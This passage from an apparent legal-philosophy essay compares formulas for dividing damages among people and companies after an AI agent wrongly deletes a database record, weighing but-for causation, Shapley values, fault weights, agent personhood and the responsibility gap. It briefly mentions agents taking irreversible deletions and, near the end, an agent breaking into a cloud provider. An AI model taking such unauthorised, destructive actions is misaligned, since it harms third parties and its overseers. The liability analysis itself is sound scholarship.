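Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, none of them could have, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern count the smallest number *k* of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the one in question. The *degree of responsibility* is then

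1 ÷ (*k* + 1),

or 0 for something that isn't a cause at all. Each supporter has a degree of 1 in the close election. In the 11–0 election the degree is 1/6, because five other people would have to switch first.

Priya and Marco each have a degree of 1, since the loss already depended on the token and on the request. The loss would have depended on Lena's remark if one fact had been different, namely if the gates had been on, so her degree is 1/2. The firm's degree is also 1/2.

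These degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares. Dividing them by 3 would make Priya and Marco pay $40,000 each and Lena and the firm $20,000 each, but nothing in the definition justifies that step. The measure may still help predict what jurors will feel, because *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) says it roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

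The answer also depends on how detailed the description of events is. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Both children are causes if the description includes only the throws, but Billy's degree of responsibility drops to 0 if it also includes which rock hit. Likewise, if the log showed that the agent had noticed the missing gate and never considered Lena's remark, her degree would be 0, even if the agent would have been willing to rely on her. But Nian and colleagues found that typical logs don't record what an agent relied on.

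### Shares that add up

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a measure whose shares always add up to the total loss. It treats the four contributions as arriving one at a time, in random order. In each order, the party whose contribution first makes the loss possible bears all of it. A party's *Shapley value* is its average share of the loss over all possible orders.

Four contributions can arrive in 24 orders. Lena is counted as responsible only when her remark arrives after both the token and the request but before the default. This happens in 2 orders (token, request, remark, default, or the same with the first two swapped), so her share is 2/24, or 1/12. The firm's share is the same. Priya and Marco divide the other 20 orders equally, so each has a share of 10/24, or 5/12.

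| Party | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya (token) | Yes | 1 | 5/12 | $50,000 |
| Marco (request) | Yes | 1 | 5/12 | $50,000 |
| Lena (remark) | No | 1/2 | 1/12 | $10,000 |
| Delivery firm (default) | No | 1/2 | 1/12 | $10,000 |

Economists have proposed using Shapley values to divide damages in lawsuits. *Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2022) uses them to divide compensation among companies that fixed prices together, and *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) applies them to wrongdoers in general. The main argument for the method is that it is the only one that meets three modest requirements: the payments cover the whole loss, parties who contributed equally pay equally, and a party's payment never falls when its own contribution grows.

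However, Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, also want a division to which nobody could reasonably object. No party or group should pay less than the damage it would have caused alone, or more than the damage it added to what the others would have caused. For Lena and the firm, the upper limit has the same problem as the but-for test. Lena added nothing given the firm's default, and the firm added nothing given Lena's remark, so the only divisions within the limits make Priya and Marco pay everything. With two fires, no division is within the limits, since each fire alone would have caused the whole loss, and Ferey and Dehez fall back on an equal split. The Shapley value therefore handles the remark and the default better than the limits do, but it doesn't guarantee a division to which nobody could reasonably object.

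### The wrong people pay

Priya and Marco would pay five-sixths of the loss, although Priya only connected a token and Marco only used a word that colleagues would have understood. The delivery firm let outsiders order deletions in another company's database without any check. Many courts would consider the firm most at fault, but it would pay only as much as Lena.

The firm owes so little because of a coincidence. If Lena had kept quiet, the default would have been necessary, and the firm, Priya and Marco would each pay $40,000. They would also each pay $40,000 if the gate the firm failed to use had been a button enforced by ordinary software, as at Mattermost, because a chat remark couldn't have pressed it. A payment rule shouldn't let the firm pay $30,000 less because a chat remark could have got past its gate.

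Ferey and Dehez respond by giving each party a weight that reflects its fault. This works well when a loss grows in stages, as in the English case *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, fell on the badly kept forecourt of the bank where she worked. A hospital then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the additional harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank alone was responsible for the fall. For the amputation, the court put 25 percent on the bank, whose carelessness had brought her to the hospital, and 75 percent on the hospital trust. The bank's total came to £81,947 and the trust's to £84,006, the same amounts that weighted Shapley values would give.

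Accidents with agents can grow in stages too. Suppose the wholesaler learned of the deletion when the customer had lost $30,000, but then took so long to restore the record that the customer lost another $90,000. Under *Webb*, the people behind the deletion would bear the first $30,000 alone and share the rest with the wholesaler. If the court put 75 percent of the later loss on the wholesaler, the wholesaler would pay $67,500 and the people behind the deletion would pay $52,500.

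The weights go badly wrong, though, when two causes were each enough. The table keeps everyone else's weight at 1 and raises the firm's.

| Firm's weight | Priya | Marco | Lena | Delivery firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $44,000 | $44,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| 10 | $40,769 | $40,769 | $30,769 | $7,692 |

The more careless the firm was, the more Lena pays. A heavier weight in effect makes a party more likely to arrive late, and late arrivals usually complete the set. But by the time the firm arrives, Lena's remark has usually completed the set already, so no weight can raise the firm's payment much above $12,000.

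A court can avoid all this by following the American Law Institute's two steps. It first separates any parts of the loss that different people caused, and then divides each part among the people who caused it, according to their responsibility. The customer's loss has only one part, because no smaller group of contributions would have caused a smaller loss. The court therefore uses causation to decide who is included and the section 8 factors to set the percentages. It might assign 50 percent ($60,000) to the firm, 25 percent ($30,000) to Marco, 20 percent ($24,000) to Priya and 5 percent ($6,000) to Lena. These percentages are a judgment rather than the result of a formula, and another court could defend quite different ones.

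Chockler and Halpern have a second measure that comes closer to what a court compares in these cases. The *degree of blame* is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations that seemed possible before they acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which one has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A lawyer can base the degree of blame on what someone should have known instead of what they did know, as with a doctor who never checked for a well-documented side effect.

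In an example with invented numbers, the firm should have expected a 20 percent chance of a harmful deletion that only a gate would prevent, and a further 10 percent chance of one that either a gate or somebody's remark would prevent. Its degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.25. If Marco should have expected a 5 percent chance that his wording would cause a wrong deletion, his degree of blame is 0.05. The firm's degree of blame is therefore five times Marco's, although its degree of responsibility was half of his. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so a court would still have to consider how easily the firm could have turned the gates on.

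Causal shares may be more useful when there is no fault to compare. In a preface to Ferey and Dehez's paper, Bruno Deffains writes that French law divides a loss by causal role when none of the people liable was at fault, or equally if causal roles can't be established. A strict liability rule for agents would often raise the question of how to divide a loss when no one was at fault.

### Adding the agent's misreading

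So far the calculation has left out the agent's mistake. The customer's record would have survived if the agent hadn't misread "stale", so the misreading was as necessary as the token and the request. If we count it as a fifth contribution, the contributions can be arranged in 120 orders. Lena pays in the 6 where the token, the request and the misreading come before her contribution and the default comes after it, so her share is 1/20, and so is the firm's. Priya, Marco and the agent divide the rest equally. Each owes 3/10, or $36,000, and Lena and the firm owe $6,000 each.

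Giving the agent a share reduces what everyone else pays, but the agent has no money to pay its share. The law has long dealt with wrongdoers who can't pay, and could treat the agent the same way.

| What happens to the agent's $36,000 | Priya | Marco | Lena | Delivery firm | Developer | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays unpaid | $36,000 | $36,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $36,000 |
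| The others cover it in proportion to their shares | $51,429 | $51,429 | $8,571 | $8,571 | $0 | $0 |
| The deployer pays it | $36,000 | $36,000 | $6,000 | $42,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The developer pays it | $36,000 | $36,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $36,000 | $0 |

Leaving the agent's share unpaid is the worst choice, because every company would then want to reduce what it owes by arguing that its agent was mostly to blame. California's AB 316 largely prevents companies from making that argument.

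Spreading the agent's share over the others is reallocation, the Uniform Comparative Fault Act's rule for bankrupt wrongdoers. The result is close to the division without the agent, so giving the agent a share would have achieved almost nothing. The comparison with bankruptcy is also weak. When a human wrongdoer turns out to have no money, that is bad luck for everyone, and sharing it is somewhat fair. But somebody put the agent to work knowing that it could never pay for its mistakes, and it makes little sense to make Lena pay for that decision.

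The agent's share should therefore go to a company that chose to supply or use it. Which company depends on why the agent misread the word. If the model often guesses at ambiguous words instead of asking, the developer is the better choice. If the firm connected the agent to a customer database without explaining what the records meant, or the system provider gave it a deletion tool with no preview, that company is mostly responsible for the misreading. Because the customer can't be expected to know which company was responsible, and can find the deployer most easily, a sensible rule would make the deployer pay first and let it claim contribution from the others. But if the court has already counted the missing safeguards in the firm's own percentage, it must not charge the firm for them again through the agent's share.

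### The responsibility tensor

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, avoid an unpayable share by listing only human parties. Each technical component, such as a model or a tool, belongs to whoever developed, deployed or maintains it. A party's causal contribution is

κ = probability of the harm, given what happened − probability of the harm without that party's decisions.

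The party's share is proportional to κ if a reasonably informed person in its position could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. The rest goes to institutions that failed to close the gap when they could have, for instance through standards, monitoring or compensation schemes. The *responsibility tensor* is a three-dimensional table indexed by party, harm and kind of responsibility, such as legal, moral or professional. Weights fixed beforehand combine the kinds into a single share.

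Hu and colleagues illustrate it with WebArena, a set of test websites on which agents carry out tasks. They trained a monitor to recognise patterns that come before a failed task. One was a badly aimed search, which typically happened a quarter of the way through the task and had an estimated failure risk of 0.510. Another was leaving the site for an outside search engine, with a risk of 0.434. They attribute the bad search to the developer of the agent's search skill, who hadn't limited what it retrieves, and the move to an outside search engine to the platform operator, who hadn't restricted navigation. The agent's developer gets some responsibility for not testing the parts together. The user gets almost none, unless they had been warned or had authorised the risk.

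The example contains no numerical shares because nobody had set the weights. The monitor also predicts failure without showing what causes it. Returning to the home page early had the highest risk, 0.857, but an agent may do that because it is already lost. Failing a task is also different from harming an outsider. Typing in a username was among the safe patterns, with a risk of 0.099, but in the shared channel and at PocketOS, the agent's use of a credential made the damage possible.

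A deeper problem is that κ is the but-for test expressed in probabilities. It is 1 for Priya and Marco and 0 for Lena and the firm. Hu and colleagues' rule against evasion says that no foreseeable contributor may escape responsibility because the system is complex, but it applies only to parties whose κ is above zero. If Priya and Marco couldn't have foreseen the misreading, the whole $120,000 would fall to unnamed institutions, and it isn't clear whom the customer could sue. Uncertainty about what the agent would have done helps a little. For example, if it would have asked anyway in 30 percent of cases with the gates on, despite Lena's remark, the firm's κ would be 0.3. Averaging over different orders, as Shapley did, would be a better fix.

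The part of Hu and colleagues' proposal worth keeping is the less mathematical requirement that every company write down its obligations, and the weights, before the agent starts work. They answer the objection that people will never agree on weights by saying an open disagreement is better than one hidden inside a calculation. Weights the companies chose among themselves would still not bind a customer.

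### Reading the agent's design as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also refuse to give the agent a share, but examine it for signs of human fault. The goals its makers gave it are evidence of what they intended. Its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could foresee. Its safeguards, or lack of them, are evidence of how much care they took.

The results go into a graph in which points represent people, companies and AI agents, and arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow gets a heavy, moderate or light weight according to the same three kinds of evidence. In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The developer had rewarded the agent for gathering data quickly, its logs had warned of probable copyright infringement,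 and its only safeguard was a simple list of blocked sites. The developer's arrow is therefore heavy and the user's is light. If the user had told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows would be heavy.

This suits the shared channel better than any of the formulas. The arrow from the delivery firm to the agent would be heavy, because the firm had removed the check on irreversible steps. Marco's would be light or moderate, and Lena's would be light. Either the remark or the default was enough on its own, but that wouldn't affect the weights, because they measure the quality of each person's choice, not whether the outcome depended on it. The agent passes influence along and owes no share itself.

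This approach gives up precision, since "heavy" could mean 50 percent or 80. Mukherjee and Chang say that the graph organises a court's judgment but does not replace it. Their example also includes unusually convenient evidence, which the developer would hold in a real case.

Mukherjee and Chang go too far when they suggest that developers can't plead ignorance of risks described in their training data. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of nearly every kind of harm, so nearly every harm would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. They leave the courts to set the boundaries. A warning in the agent's own log just before it acted is much better evidence that the harm was foreseeable, at least against a company that could have read it in time.

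### If agents answered for their own choices

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, is more willing to hold the agent responsible. Burgess draws on Promise Theory, which describes how independent parts of a system cooperate when no part can make promises for another. Whoever receives a request decides whether to act on it, so responsibility lies downstream, with the receiver. A language model needn't answer a prompt, the agent needn't follow the model's answer, and a database needn't accept the agent's command. Burgess concludes that autonomous agents are responsible for their own choices, and imagines the law treating an agent first as an artifact, then as a minor, and later as a responsible individual.

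On this view, Marco and Lena only made suggestions, which the agent was free to refuse. But human helpers can refuse suggestions too, and the law still holds people liable for giving careless instructions. Followed consistently, the principle would also make the customer responsible, because the customer was furthest downstream. Burgess notes that a receiver can protect itself by accepting offers from several providers. That is good engineering advice, but not having a second supplier would be a poor reason to make the customer bear the loss.

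Burgess doesn't go that far, and says that the agent's owner keeps "the ultimate responsibility". For the customer, this has the same result as charging the agent's share to the deployer. The customer would be worse off if the agent were treated as a minor, because parents in common-law countries don't automatically pay for their children's carelessness. The customer would have to prove that the deployer had supervised the agent badly.

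An agent would need legal personhood to owe money itself. Mukherjee and Chang oppose this but survey both sides. Supporters point out that companies are legal persons without minds, and that legal personality is divisible, so an agent could have a duty to pay compensation without a right to vote. Alicia Lai has proposed treating advanced AI like a limited company that must carry insurance, with its creators liable only for egregious conduct. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended exploring the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea.

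The attraction for victims is that they could claim from one insured defendant. The customer wouldn't have to find out whether Marco, the firm or the developer had been careless. The main objection is that the new person would shield the people behind it from liability. If the agent had $10,000 and no insurance, and each party owed only its own share, the customer would lose $26,000 of the agent's $36,000 share. Under Lai's proposal the agent would be insured, but the delivery firm might owe nothing beyond the premiums, because its default was probably careless and not egregious. Joanna Bryson and two co-authors warn of a "legal black hole" that absorbs human responsibility and can't itself be punished.

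Insurance is the useful part of the proposal, and it doesn't require personhood. Legislators could make deployers insure their agents, as drivers must insure their cars. Roman law also provided for claims without personhood, under the cruel institution of slavery. Enslaved people had no legal personality, but some managed a fund, the *peculium*, for their owner. The owner was fully liable for contracts made on the owner's orders, and liable up to the value of the fund for other dealings connected with it. A deployer could similarly set aside money for its agent's mistakes, while remaining fully liable for its own carelessness.

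### The responsibility gap

Much of this debate goes back to a 2004 article by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn can't predict what the machines will do, and that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they can neither predict nor control. Since the machine can't be responsible either, the result is a *responsibility gap*, and society must either accept it or give up such machines. Mukherjee and Chang think that systems of many agents widen the gap, because each handover between agents hides more of the human choices.

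Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap, because he thinks the ways people hold one another responsible can adapt to new cases. Peter Königs asks why a gap would be so bad even if it existed. A simpler reply is that blame, like negligence, doesn't require anyone to foresee exactly how the harm will happen. The delivery firm turned the gates off even though it could easily have predicted that an agent would eventually misread something.

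This reply covers most of the cases so far, because somebody usually left out an obvious check. It doesn't cover the version of Alice's case in which everyone took reasonable care and her agent still broke into the cloud provider. Matthias seems to be right that nobody deserves blame there. Under strict liability, the cloud provider would still get its $200,000 back, but there would be no wrongdoer to apologize.
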